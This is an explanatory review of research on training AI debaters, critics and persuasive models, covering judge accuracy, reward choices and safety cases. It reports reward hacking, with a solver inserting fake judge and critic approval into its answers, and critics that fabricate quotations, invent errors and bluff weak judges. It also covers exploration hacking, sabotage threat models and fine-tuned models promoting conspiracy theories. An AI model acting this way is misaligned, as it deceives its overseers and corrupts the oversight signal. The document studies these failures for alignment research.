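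Most of the loss is the cross-entropy between the two preferences, −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ), which is lowest when they are equal. In the example, the part in square brackets has to reach 3.5, so the model must make X about 33 times more likely relative to Y than it was before. Standard DPO sets P to 1 for every pair, so it would keep increasing this ratio. Arnesen and colleagues also add a small term, weighted at 0.005, to make the better speech more likely in absolute terms. This term has a plus sign in their formula, which would have the opposite effect because training minimises the loss, but the intended effect is clear from the text.

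The researchers tested other ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. Models trained on the logarithm of that confidence, or on its log-odds, beat the SFT model in 79% and 76% of debates, but each won only about 41% or 42% of debates against a model trained on the plain confidence. The choice of reward affects how hard a debater tries when it has a bad case. A logarithmic score like the students' rewards raising the judge's confidence from 5% to 20% far more than raising it from 75% to 90%, while the plain confidence score rewards both equally.

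Both speeches in a pair always defended the same answer in the same debate, so self-play never compared arguing for the right answer with arguing for the wrong one. Like imitation, it had no term in its objective that rewarded truth. The target defended the wrong answer in half of the debates, and in those, training reinforced the speech that left the judge more confident in that answer. The truth advantage could still grow, but only if the habits that won debates happened to help the correct side more, as quoting more plausibly does.

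Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds of this training. Each round added 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions. The second round started again from the SFT model and used the pairs from both rounds.

### Better debaters and more convincing consultants

To measure skill, the researchers had models from different points in training debate each other on questions that none of them had trained on. Each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the model that received the higher average confidence from the judge won. The SFT model's estimated win rate against an average opponent was 31%, and the fully trained model's was 67%. The fully trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the SFT model.

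To measure judge accuracy, each model debated a copy of itself on 433 questions. Accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained model than with the SFT model. The gain is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain it (p < 10⁻⁶). Because copies of one model were debating, a 4-point gain in accuracy means the truth advantage grew by about 8 points, which fits the hopeful prediction.

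General skill grew much more, however, and nobody has published how much of that growth was in arguing for correct answers and how much was in arguing for incorrect ones. Each tournament win combines one debate on each side. The SFT model could have served as the fixed opponent needed to test the sceptics' prediction, but the paper doesn't report how often the trained model beat it when defending a wrong answer.

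The consultants provide a clearer test because they had no opponent. The judge believed the SFT consultant 36% of the time and the fully trained one 50% of the time (the paper also gives the second figure as 52%), while judge accuracy showed no trend. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, the judge believed consultants with the right answer 36 points more often than those with the wrong answer throughout, so both rates must have risen by the same amount. The rate for right answers would have risen from 54% at first to 68% at the end, and the rate for wrong answers from 18% to 32%. Arnesen and colleagues don't report this breakdown, and their accuracy figures for consultancy are noisy, but their results imply something close to it. On these estimates, training nearly doubled how often the consultant convinced the judge of a wrong answer, as the sceptics would expect.

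The debater and the consultant had learned from similar text, and both trained on the same judge's confidence in their assigned answer. They differed in that the judge also read an opponent's speeches when it set the debater's reward. This seems to have affected how the models argued. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the SFT debater. The fully trained consultant quoted 70% fewer than the SFT consultant, a barely significant difference, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one, so low-effort tactics earn less reward when there is an opponent.

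They also checked whether the models had just learned one judge's weaknesses, by having GPT-4o, another OpenAI model that they had not trained, judge the same models. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Much of the consultant's new persuasiveness worked only on the judge it had trained against, which suggests judge hacking. The debater's skills carried over to GPT-4o, but the two judges come from the same company and might share weaknesses. No people judged these debates, and Carro and colleagues found that the same debates can affect human and AI judges quite differently.

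### What the judge used

Arnesen and colleagues tried to find out which part of debate helps. Besides ordinary consultancy, they tested two stronger versions. In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer, the judge scores them separately, and the researchers combine the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. The table gives judge accuracy averaged over training and splits the questions by whether the SFT debater picked the correct answer when free to choose which one to defend.

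| Format | All questions | SFT debater picks correctly | SFT debater picks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate comes from the judge hearing a case for each answer and being able to compare them. Letting the debaters respond to each other adds at most two points, and even that may have another cause. In a separate experiment, the judge was just as accurate with one-turn debates, where the debaters couldn't reply to each other, as with two-turn debates.

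Those one-turn debates also show an effect of the training itself. With a single turn, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, who sees one speech for each answer. The models started out equal, but in the second half of training the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant. Debate training seems to have taught the model to write more informative speeches, even though the model made little use of rebuttal.

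In this experiment, the debaters' replies hardly affected the verdicts, perhaps because the judge couldn't use good rebuttals or had none to read. This is a problem for the hopeful prediction, which relies partly on skill at rebuttal, and for the usual answer to the worry that rewarding wins rewards lying. When asked about that worry after a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael replied that the method has to rely on the other debater pointing out lies, and on judges who accept arguments only from debaters acting in good faith.

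### The speeches themselves

The published transcripts suggest that good rebuttals were rare. Arnesen and colleagues print debates on two randomly chosen questions, each argued by the original Llama model, the SFT model and the fully trained model. The original Llama opens by greeting the ladies and gentlemen and the esteemed judge, and marks no quotations from the story. The SFT model drops the greetings and quotes the story, but it gets stuck repeating the same few sentences. It also copies the form of a rebuttal without the content, attacking the opponent's argument in its opening speeches before the opponent has made one. In one debate, an opponent mentions that a character was wearing a space suit, and the model replies that the space suit is metaphorical.

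The other debate is about what a man in a story wanted to ask his girlfriend. One side has to argue that he wanted her to live with him for a while. The quotations mostly support this, since he had been rehearsing a proposal that she be "provisionally" his. The SFT debater on that side makes one good rebuttal. When its opponent quotes the man's private admission that he loved her more than that, the debater replies that his private feelings don't show what he planned to ask.

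The fully trained debater on the same side handles this worse. In its opening speech, it twice states that the opponent's quotation is not in the text, although the opponent has not yet spoken. In its reply, it repeats the accusation about a genuine quotation, then quotes the same sentence itself. The judge could see that the software had marked the sentence as genuine. The opponent pads both speeches with a long passage in which the man kicks a broken lift door, and presents this as proof of his commitment to marriage.

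Two questions are too few to show how common such behaviour was, but they show why the 96% increase in quoted words is weak evidence of honesty. Some of the added quotations had nothing to do with the question, and the debater with the stronger case still made a false accusation. A trained consultant similarly misattributed a line that one man says to another, first to the man being addressed and then to a woman the two men were arguing about. The software approved the quotation both times because the words were genuine.

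The software did, however, expose invented quotations by showing the judge a warning. Only one is flagged in the printed transcripts, from an SFT consultant, and the paper doesn't report how often each model invented them. A debater that stops inventing quotations under these conditions may only have learned that the judge will see the warning. The students had worked under a similar rule and turned to selective quotation instead.

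### What the human text contributed

Arnesen and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline, so the 4-point gain comes entirely from self-play. They report no win rate or judge accuracy for the original Llama, so we cannot tell whether training on transcripts made the judge more or less accurate. They also did not test self-play without the transcripts. The debater may have needed them to learn to quote at all, or a few GPT-4 speeches or a better prompt might have worked just as well.

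Even a comparison with the original Llama would not isolate the effect of the human arguments, because GPT-4 wrote nearly four fifths of the speeches. In earlier experiments with one-turn debates, the team fine-tuned two other open models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, on only human transcripts, about 100 of them. These models became briefer and more combative, used more evidence, and seemed to pick up the students' slang. When the team added GPT-4's debates to Mixtral's training data, the model won more often and used less slang, but it was trained on more than nine times as many transcripts, so both the source and the amount of text had changed. These observations fit the idea that human transcripts teach a manner of arguing, but they don't show any effect on honesty.

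When the SFT debater could choose which answer to defend, it picked the correct one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the only figure that bears on which side a model would choose. Arnesen and colleagues used it to sort questions by difficulty, which produced the split in the table. They didn't repeat the test with the original Llama or the fully trained debater, so it can't show whether either stage of training changed the model's choices. They also didn't ask the model neutrally what it believed, and many of the wrong choices may have been sincere mistakes by a small model reading a long story.

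The judge was right 77% of the time, more often than the debater, and was right in 65.7% of the debates where the debater would have picked the wrong answer. This is encouraging because it means a debate can reveal more than the debater's own choice would. But the judge was a much stronger model than the debater, and its only disadvantage was not having the story, whereas debate is meant for judges that are weaker than the debaters. Michael and colleagues had also warned that these stories are in the public domain, so an AI judge may have seen them during training. That could inflate all the accuracy figures, although it wouldn't easily explain why accuracy rose as the debaters improved.

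In 2023, Michael and colleagues proposed an experiment closer to a test of honesty. The debater would choose its own answer and defend it, and people would keep correcting the AI judge as the debaters improved. Arnesen and colleagues instead assigned the answers and left the judge unchanged. Michael and colleagues had also advised against using only debaters already trained to be helpful and honest, since such models might never discover the best dishonest strategies. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been trained as an assistant, so the dishonest side may have been weaker than it could have been.

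In his talk, Michael said that the work so far had made the supervisor more accurate, but that the goal was to train models that are themselves robustly truthful. He said the field was still quite far from that goal. Arnesen and colleagues did not test whether their debater had become more or less honest when answering ordinary questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a more recent study, also leaves deception and sycophancy to future work. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, researchers starting a series of debate-training experiments say that little work has used debate as a training reward. They worry that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate.

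Other researchers have fine-tuned models on human debate text without asking whether this made them honest. Mezza, Zhang and colleagues compiled OpenDebateEvidence, a collection of more than 3.5 million documents from American high school and college debating, and fine-tuned language models on it to summarise arguments. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), a test of how well language models judge debate speeches, includes speeches from two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one fine-tuned on speeches and the other on arguments. The speeches in the test address questions with no agreed correct answer, such as whether to abandon social media, so its scores can't show whether a model argues better for the truth.

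## Debaters trained by reward without human arguments

Several teams have trained or selected debaters using only a judge's verdicts, without giving them human debates to imitate. Their results suggest what reward alone produces, and therefore what human arguments would need to add. The comparison is loose because no team ran the same training with and without human transcripts, and all the models had already learned from vast amounts of human writing, including many arguments, before anyone rewarded them for debating.

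### Early results on the reading test

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic trained versions of the company's Claude 2 model to debate QuALITY questions with two possible answers. The judge, another model, couldn't see the story. For each question, the debater wrote one argument for each answer without seeing the opposing argument, so half of its arguments defended wrong answers. Software marked the genuine quotations, and the judge was told to trust only those.

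The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. If the judge's scores for answers A and B were a and b, the argument for A earned a − b and the argument for B earned b − a. Each reward was the logarithm of the odds the judge gave to the answer being argued for, regardless of which answer was correct. At first the debater also earned a reward from a model of human preferences, but later runs without it gave similar results.

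The debaters won more often as training went on, but judge accuracy showed no strong trend with debater strength. The advantage of arguing for the truth therefore stayed about the same, as the sceptics would predict. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were too weak to show an effect. Training the judge on the correct answers raised its accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the gain came from reading the arguments better.

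In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a more hopeful result on the same reading test without training any debaters. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N versions of a speech and a second model, which also couldn't see the story, picks the most persuasive. The debaters argued for three rounds, and software again checked their quotations. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer when GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech.

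| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

To find out whether persuasion favoured the truth, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters. They gave each one two Elo ratings (the scale that chess players use), one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect answers. If these ratings are C and I, a copy with the correct answer should beat a copy with the incorrect one with probability

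1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400))

A gap of 200 points gives 76%, a truth advantage of 52 percentage points. The gap was wider for debaters that were more persuasive overall, and judges were more accurate when those debaters faced copies of themselves. This matches the hopeful prediction. Part of the trend only shows that better language models make better debaters, because the choice of model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness. But accuracy also rose with more selection in a narrower comparison of debaters built on GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1.

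In consultancy, the same selection made judges less accurate, because consultants with wrong answers gained the most from it. Khan and colleagues suggest that assistant training had already made the models good at defending correct answers but bad at defending incorrect ones, so they had more room to improve at defending incorrect answers.

In a further test in the study, judges did best when they saw only the debaters' quotations, worse with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. The arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with human writers: the excerpts they chose helped judges, but their arguments added nothing. The choice of evidence may therefore be the most useful thing to learn from human debate transcripts.

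Khan and colleagues also tried training a judge on human text, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the New York University debates. The model improved when trained to predict only the correct answer, but got worse when trained to reproduce the human judges' written reasoning. They think imitating human reasoning kept the model from learning a way of deliberating that suited it.

### Critics that attack everything

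The main experiments of 2026 used a different debate format. A solver proposes its own answer to an open question, a critic responds, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. This is closer to the 2018 proposal because no one assigns the solver a false answer to defend. However, the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the answer, so the reward effectively commits it to arguing against the answer, even when the answer is right.

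In a small experiment that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses as concurrent work, researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, in both debate roles on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in some runs and the same Qwen model in others. Solutions became more accurate in every run. With the smaller judge, debate worked better than training a lone solver on the judge's verdicts, but not as well as training on the true answers.

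The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, usually calling it incomplete or not a real proof. In a version with four turns, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and its verdicts became much less accurate. This judge hacking by the critic also happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly.

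The solver kept improving under such a judge because the training method compared eight attempts at the same question and reinforced those that scored above their average. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. It is wrong about most correct solutions, but they still score higher on average than incorrect ones, so training pushes the solver in the right direction. The signal would disappear only if the judge accepted both at the same rate. A solver can therefore learn to give right answers from debates in which the critic is thoroughly dishonest and the verdicts are mostly wrong.

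The researchers presented these runs as an illustration. The main results came from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the lone solver. The model could also solve most of the questions before training, which left little room for improvement.

### Google DeepMind's test against a lone solver

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a paper from Google DeepMind, used harder problems and stronger models. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters of RLHF. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself and did not change during training.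 The model being trained began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

One model played both solver and critic, reasoning privately in each role before writing the text the judge saw. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team knew the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained a lone solver directly on them.

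A lone solver trained on the judge's verdicts soon learned to hack the judge, and its reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked and began to fall. It added comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch if the eighth of nine letters is already done. The solver answered 128 instead of 704 because it missed that the ninth letter might also be done, or might arrive at any point in the afternoon. It then added approving remarks from an imaginary critic and judge, along with several lines about being rewarded, and the real judge accepted the answer.

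The solver trained with a critic reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% for the solver trained alone and 77.3% for the solver trained on true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because on a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

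To see whether the judge was still doing its job, the team measured the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN count the correct and incorrect solutions that it rejects. Ordinary accuracy can hide a hacked judge. If the judge accepts 74 of 75 correct solutions and 24 of 25 incorrect ones, its accuracy is 75% but its MCC is only 0.08. The judge's MCC fell steadily as the lone solver trained, but held up much longer in debate.

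The two-point difference in peak accuracy rests on three runs of the lone solver and four of the debate. The team puts the probability that debate's peak is higher at 99.87%, but warns that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. Debate's accuracy may have lasted partly because slower learning delayed judge hacking. To keep the two-player game stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because matches between earlier and later versions suggest that both roles had largely stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held up after that.

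All of this depended on limiting the length of the critiques. Without a limit, critics wrote longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that accuracy then collapsed. Penalties for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The researchers think that debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default unless the players are restricted.

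### Honest instructions and an adversarial reward

The DeepMind team gave the critic one of two sets of instructions. The "Honest Broker" prompt told the critic that its first duty was to the truth. It was to confirm a correct solution, point out only errors that changed the answer, and treat misleading the judge as a failure. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If the critic found no error, it was to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking, without admitting that it had found none.

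The choice of prompt made no lasting difference. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, and under both prompts it learned to attack and nitpick. It received reward for rejections regardless of its instructions about honesty.

Some of the critic's attacks were fair. In one problem, the solver had to minimise an expression and worked out a lower bound for one quantity in it. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that the quantity could never reach that bound, so the claimed minimum was impossible. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the solution. In another debate, the solution was right, but the critic invented a contradiction in how it handled a special case. The judge worked through the steps and accepted the solution. The critic was trying to win both debates, and the judge reached the right verdict in each by checking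 the argument.

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic mostly bluffed against this judge. It made up quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold or capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver write a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. But the solver's rebuttals also filled up with capitals and accusations, so the debating got worse while the solutions improved, as in the smaller experiment.

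In another test, the team told the solver to work out the correct answer in private, then plant a subtle mistake and present a wrong answer convincingly. At first the solver followed these instructions, sometimes clumsily, and one solution included a remark that the answer was supposed to be wrong. After training on the judge's verdicts, the solver ignored the prompt and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a solver with normal instructions. This happened with and without a critic. The team's explanation is that solving a problem was an easier way to convince the judge than defending a planted error.

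The critic was prompted to defend wrong solutions and to invent flaws in correct ones. The reward also favoured attacking correct solutions, so with the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training. The solver, by contrast, lost its dishonesty during training because being dishonest didn't increase its reward. The team calls prompted dishonesty a fairly mild test, since a model that has learned dishonest habits during earlier training might not give them up so easily.

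The critic attacked correct solutions even though it could learn to recognise them. When the team rewarded it simply for labelling solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge was too stubborn or too noisy to learn from, which would make honesty hard to learn even when the reward favours it.

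The researchers do not regard a lying critic as a failure of the method. Their post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, and explains that only the solver's first answer would remain when people use the model. They admit that the shouting does not inspire confidence. Another worry is that the solver and critic share one set of weights, so the model that gives the answers has also practised bluffing. The researchers did not test whether this affects its other behaviour. Overall, debate training taught the solver to give more correct answers but made the critic use evidence less honestly.

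### Does the critic need training?

If training makes critics dishonest, it would be simpler to leave them untrained. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) by selecting among samples instead of updating a model. For each question, it collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and in some versions 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. With rebuttals, this took about 52,500 calls to the debater model per question and cost around $500 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

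The group could then simulate different amounts of pressure on each player without generating anything new. Rank the N solutions from worst to best by the judge's score. If someone draws n of them at random, with replacement, and keeps the best, the chance of ending up with the solution at rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being picked when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, picks the critiques most damaging to the solution. The procedure first chooses critiques for each solution, then favours the solutions that hold up best against them.

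Without a critic, more selection on programming problems produced solutions that the judge rated higher but that were correct less often. Adding an ordinary prompted critic fixed this. Selecting the critic's most damaging critiques made no detectable further difference. On programming problems and visual puzzles, debate also helped more than letting the solver think longer. On formal proofs, extra thinking worked better, and adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy. The main results cover only 28 questions, and the group says its method could have missed a small benefit from stronger critics.

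The DeepMind team reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In its preliminary experiments, a solver that trained against a fixed critic did no better than a lone solver, and sometimes did worse. Both findings may be right, because thousands of training steps can teach a solver a trick that works on every question, which choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions to a single question can't do. A fixed critic might therefore work under light selection but fail once the solver has had time to learn its weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that training the critic may matter only once the solver has begun to exploit the prompted critic.

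If so, a critic that only imitated human critiques would have the same problem as any other fixed critic. It might be useful at first, but over a long training run, the solver would probably learn which errors the critic always misses.

Training has to preserve the strengths that Elasky and colleagues found in untrained critics that were free to agree. In the three pairs of models where a critic helped, judges became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution and hardly more likely to reject a right one. This improvement is valuable for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the solver for it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. When these critics made mistakes, they mostly approved of wrong solutions and seldom invented flaws. The critics trained to win against the weaker judges in the other experiments did the reverse.

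Elasky and colleagues also read samples of the judges' explanations to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves. In the three successful pairs, judges had done so in at least 97% of the sampled cases from Qwen and Claude Opus debates and at least 91% of those from Gemini debates. One unsuccessful judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. A critic in training could easily mislead such a judge, since a confident false objection would work as well as a true one.

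### Human arguments as a starting point

The debaters in these experiments learned from reward without human transcripts, and the reward largely determined how honest they became. Human arguments could still provide a starting point for such training, but their effect would depend on whether training erases what debaters learned from them or builds on it.

Some researchers expect an honest style learned from human debaters to fade during training by reward. The group that ran the smaller mathematics experiment separates choices that set where training begins, such as prompts and initial weights, from choices that drive it, such as the order of turns and the rules for judging. They care more about the second kind because the effects of the starting point may fade over a long run, although they think it can also influence where training ends up. The "Honest Broker" prompt supports their view.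 It spent a few hundred words on duty to the truth, but its effect didn't last under the reward, and the effect of learning from human debaters may not either.

But prompts are a weak test of this. A model can learn to ignore a prompt through a small change to its weights, whereas fine-tuning on thousands of speeches changes the weights themselves. DPO, which Arnesen and colleagues used, also keeps the model close to its starting point, so habits learned from the transcripts would fade more slowly than under a method without that constraint.

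The case for human examples is that reward can only reinforce what a model tries. Suppose a model produces a decisive rebuttal once in 10,000 attempts, and training samples eight attempts per question. The chance of seeing at least one decisive rebuttal on a given question is about 0.08%. If fine-tuning on human debates makes the rebuttal appear once in 100 attempts, the chance rises to about 8%. Human examples could therefore speed up training, and they may also keep a model from settling permanently on a worse strategy because it never finds the better one.

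Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explain why settling on a worse strategy would be serious. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They argue that debate training brings the agent to an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better on average with any other strategy. They say that the agent then gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, that further training during use keeps the fraction small, and that a few errors can't do great harm in this setting. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so their argument leaves open how fairly a debater uses evidence.

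The first step depends on exploration. When training stops producing gains, this only shows that the debaters have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. A much better strategy might still exist that neither debater has tried. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. To detect this, they suggest training one debater further while holding the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly drops, it probably wasn't holding back. They also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward better exploration would bring. They don't know how to get reliable guarantees and call this a major gap in their argument.

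Buhl and colleagues imagine starting from a model that has only learned to predict text, and they don't discuss human debates as an intermediate step. But their argument suggests that if every equilibrium training might reach is honest, human arguments can only help training reach one, not make the final debater any more honest. One obstacle they mention is that a model may know something from having seen many examples but be unable to turn it into a step-by-step argument. Human debaters turn such knowledge into arguments all the time, and their transcripts could show a model how. A few transcripts would do little, though, to change a model that was deliberately avoiding a strategy.

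Human transcripts also make it easier for a model to find bad strategies, such as the New York students' selective quotations. Training would then keep whatever worked on the judge. Selective quotations could disappear if the judge checked the source, but they would become more common if the judge was careless, as the invented errors did in the DeepMind experiment. This isn't entirely bad for a safety case, since an honest debater needs to face deceptive opponents to learn how to beat them. But adding human examples before the judge is reliable could make things worse.

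The need for examples also seems to depend on the model and the task. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues' small model rarely wrote a good rebuttal even after fine-tuning. By 2026, DeepMind's critic could find real errors in difficult mathematics without first training on debate transcripts, but it learned only slowly how to convince a weaker judge of something true. Human examples might help most with that skill, because the New York debaters had spent months explaining a story to judges who couldn't read it. Nobody has yet tried giving such examples to a critic whose reward depends on the judge reaching the right verdict.

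## Fine-tuning on a dataset of persuasive arguments

The debates described so far all had a correct answer, and most included someone who could object to a false claim. Much persuasive writing addresses questions with no agreed answer and presents only one side. Anthropic published a collection of such arguments in 2024, and two teams have since fine-tuned small language models on it. Their experiments show what a model learns from one-sided arguments when it has no opponent, but people wrote only about an eighth of the text.

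### Who wrote the arguments

Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built the dataset for *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), which compared models with human writers. They chose 28 topics on which few people have fixed opinions, such as content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration. Each topic had a supporting and an opposing claim, 56 in total. Three people defended each claim in about 250 words, in any style they liked, and the most persuasive writer earned a bonus.

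Five Claude models defended the same claims, each under four prompts. One prompt asked for a compelling case, one for the rhetorical techniques of an expert persuader, and one for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the models to deceive by making up facts, statistics and sources.

Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated it again. An argument's score was the average change among three readers. Most readers' ratings stayed the same or rose by one point. As a check, other readers read arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their minds.

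The human arguments had the highest average score, although the best model, Claude 3 Opus, did not score significantly lower. Of the four prompts, the deceptive one was the most persuasive overall. Logic and evidence persuaded readers more than emotional language did, even when the evidence was false. Durmus and colleagues suggest that people may not check what they read. These readers had no certified quotations and no opposing debater to help them, so writers faced no penalty for inventing statistics.

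People wrote about 13% of the arguments in the dataset, a smaller share than the 22% in Arnesen and colleagues' debate data. Three people wrote about each of 56 claims, which makes 168 human arguments, and five models with four prompts each produced 1,120 more. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), who used the dataset for *Emergent Persuasion*, count 1,294 in total. The human arguments suit the question because their writers were assigned sides and could earn money by persuading. But neither team trained a model on the human arguments alone, so any effect they found could come entirely from imitating Claude.

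The dataset also can't show whether training helps the true side more than the false one, because claims like "emotional AI companions should be regulated" can't be marked correct or incorrect. Arguments for such claims can still contain false statements, and the dataset includes many that a model was allowed to invent.

### Persuading without an instruction to persuade

Chang and colleagues tested whether training on harmless persuasion makes a model promote harmful beliefs without being asked. They first removed 280 deceptive arguments. This equals 56 claims times five models, so they seem to have removed everything the models wrote under the deceptive prompt. They describe the remaining 1,014 arguments as factual, but removing the deceptive ones doesn't ensure that the rest are true. The human writers, who wrote about one in six of the remaining arguments, were free to exaggerate, and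 models can invent statistics even when they aren't told to deceive.

The team then used ordinary SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with each claim as the user's message and an argument for it as the model's reply. The training did not use the readers' ratings.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test. It counts a reply as a persuasion attempt if the reply appears meant to shape someone's beliefs, attitudes or plans, even if it fails. The benchmark has 100 claims in each of six categories. One model plays a user who barely believes the claim, the model under test replies, and a third model labels the reply. In the original version, the model under test is told to persuade. With those instructions, GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 plainly harmful claims, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts.

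Chang and colleagues removed the instruction to persuade, so the model could agree with the user, disagree or present both sides. They also tested a version of Qwen that they had fine-tuned on an "evil persona", a set of malicious replies written by another Claude model. The table shows how often each model's first reply argued for the claim. For two cells, the researchers report only the direction of the change.

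| Type of claim | Original model | After persuasion training | After "evil persona" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and harmless | 91% | higher | 6% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% | not given |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% | lower |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% | 82% |

After persuasion training, the model argued for conspiracy theories more than twice as often. This matters for honest debate because training on arguments for assigned sides changed which claims the model promoted when it could choose its own side. The result resembles emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour, except that the examples here were supposed to be harmless.

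The published replies show how the model's manner changed. When a user doubted that fresh juice tastes better than bottled juice, the original model called this a thoughtful view and weighed both options, while the fine-tuned model called the taste of fresh juice unparalleled. When a user supported legal limits on AI, the fine-tuned model replied that such limits stifle progress. In the worst example, a user condemned kidnapping and torture. The fine-tuned model called that view deeply troubling and said such measures might sometimes be needed to protect others.

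The change may be partly due to the model learning to disagree with the user. The simulated user always doubted the claim, so a model that contradicted everybody would have argued for true facts and conspiracy theories alike. The flat result on controversial claims counts somewhat against this explanation, but it is hard to interpret because the test counted only arguments for the claim as attempts, so it missed any replies that argued firmly against it. Testing the model on users who already believed the conspiracy theories would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that had learned to promote the theories would encourage these users, while one that had only learned to disagree would argue with them.

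#### Why an attempt is not a lie

A persuasion attempt can be honest. The original model scored 91% in the category where users doubt a true fact, because the benchmark counts explaining why the fact is true as an attempt. A high rate is good in that category but bad for conspiracy theories, so the overall number of attempts doesn't measure honesty.

A 7-billion-parameter model may believe a false conspiracy theory, so its argument for the theory is not always a lie. MASK uses neutral questions to check what a model believes, but Chang and colleagues did not. Their results show that the model promoted more claims that are probably false, which is a problem for users whatever the model believed.

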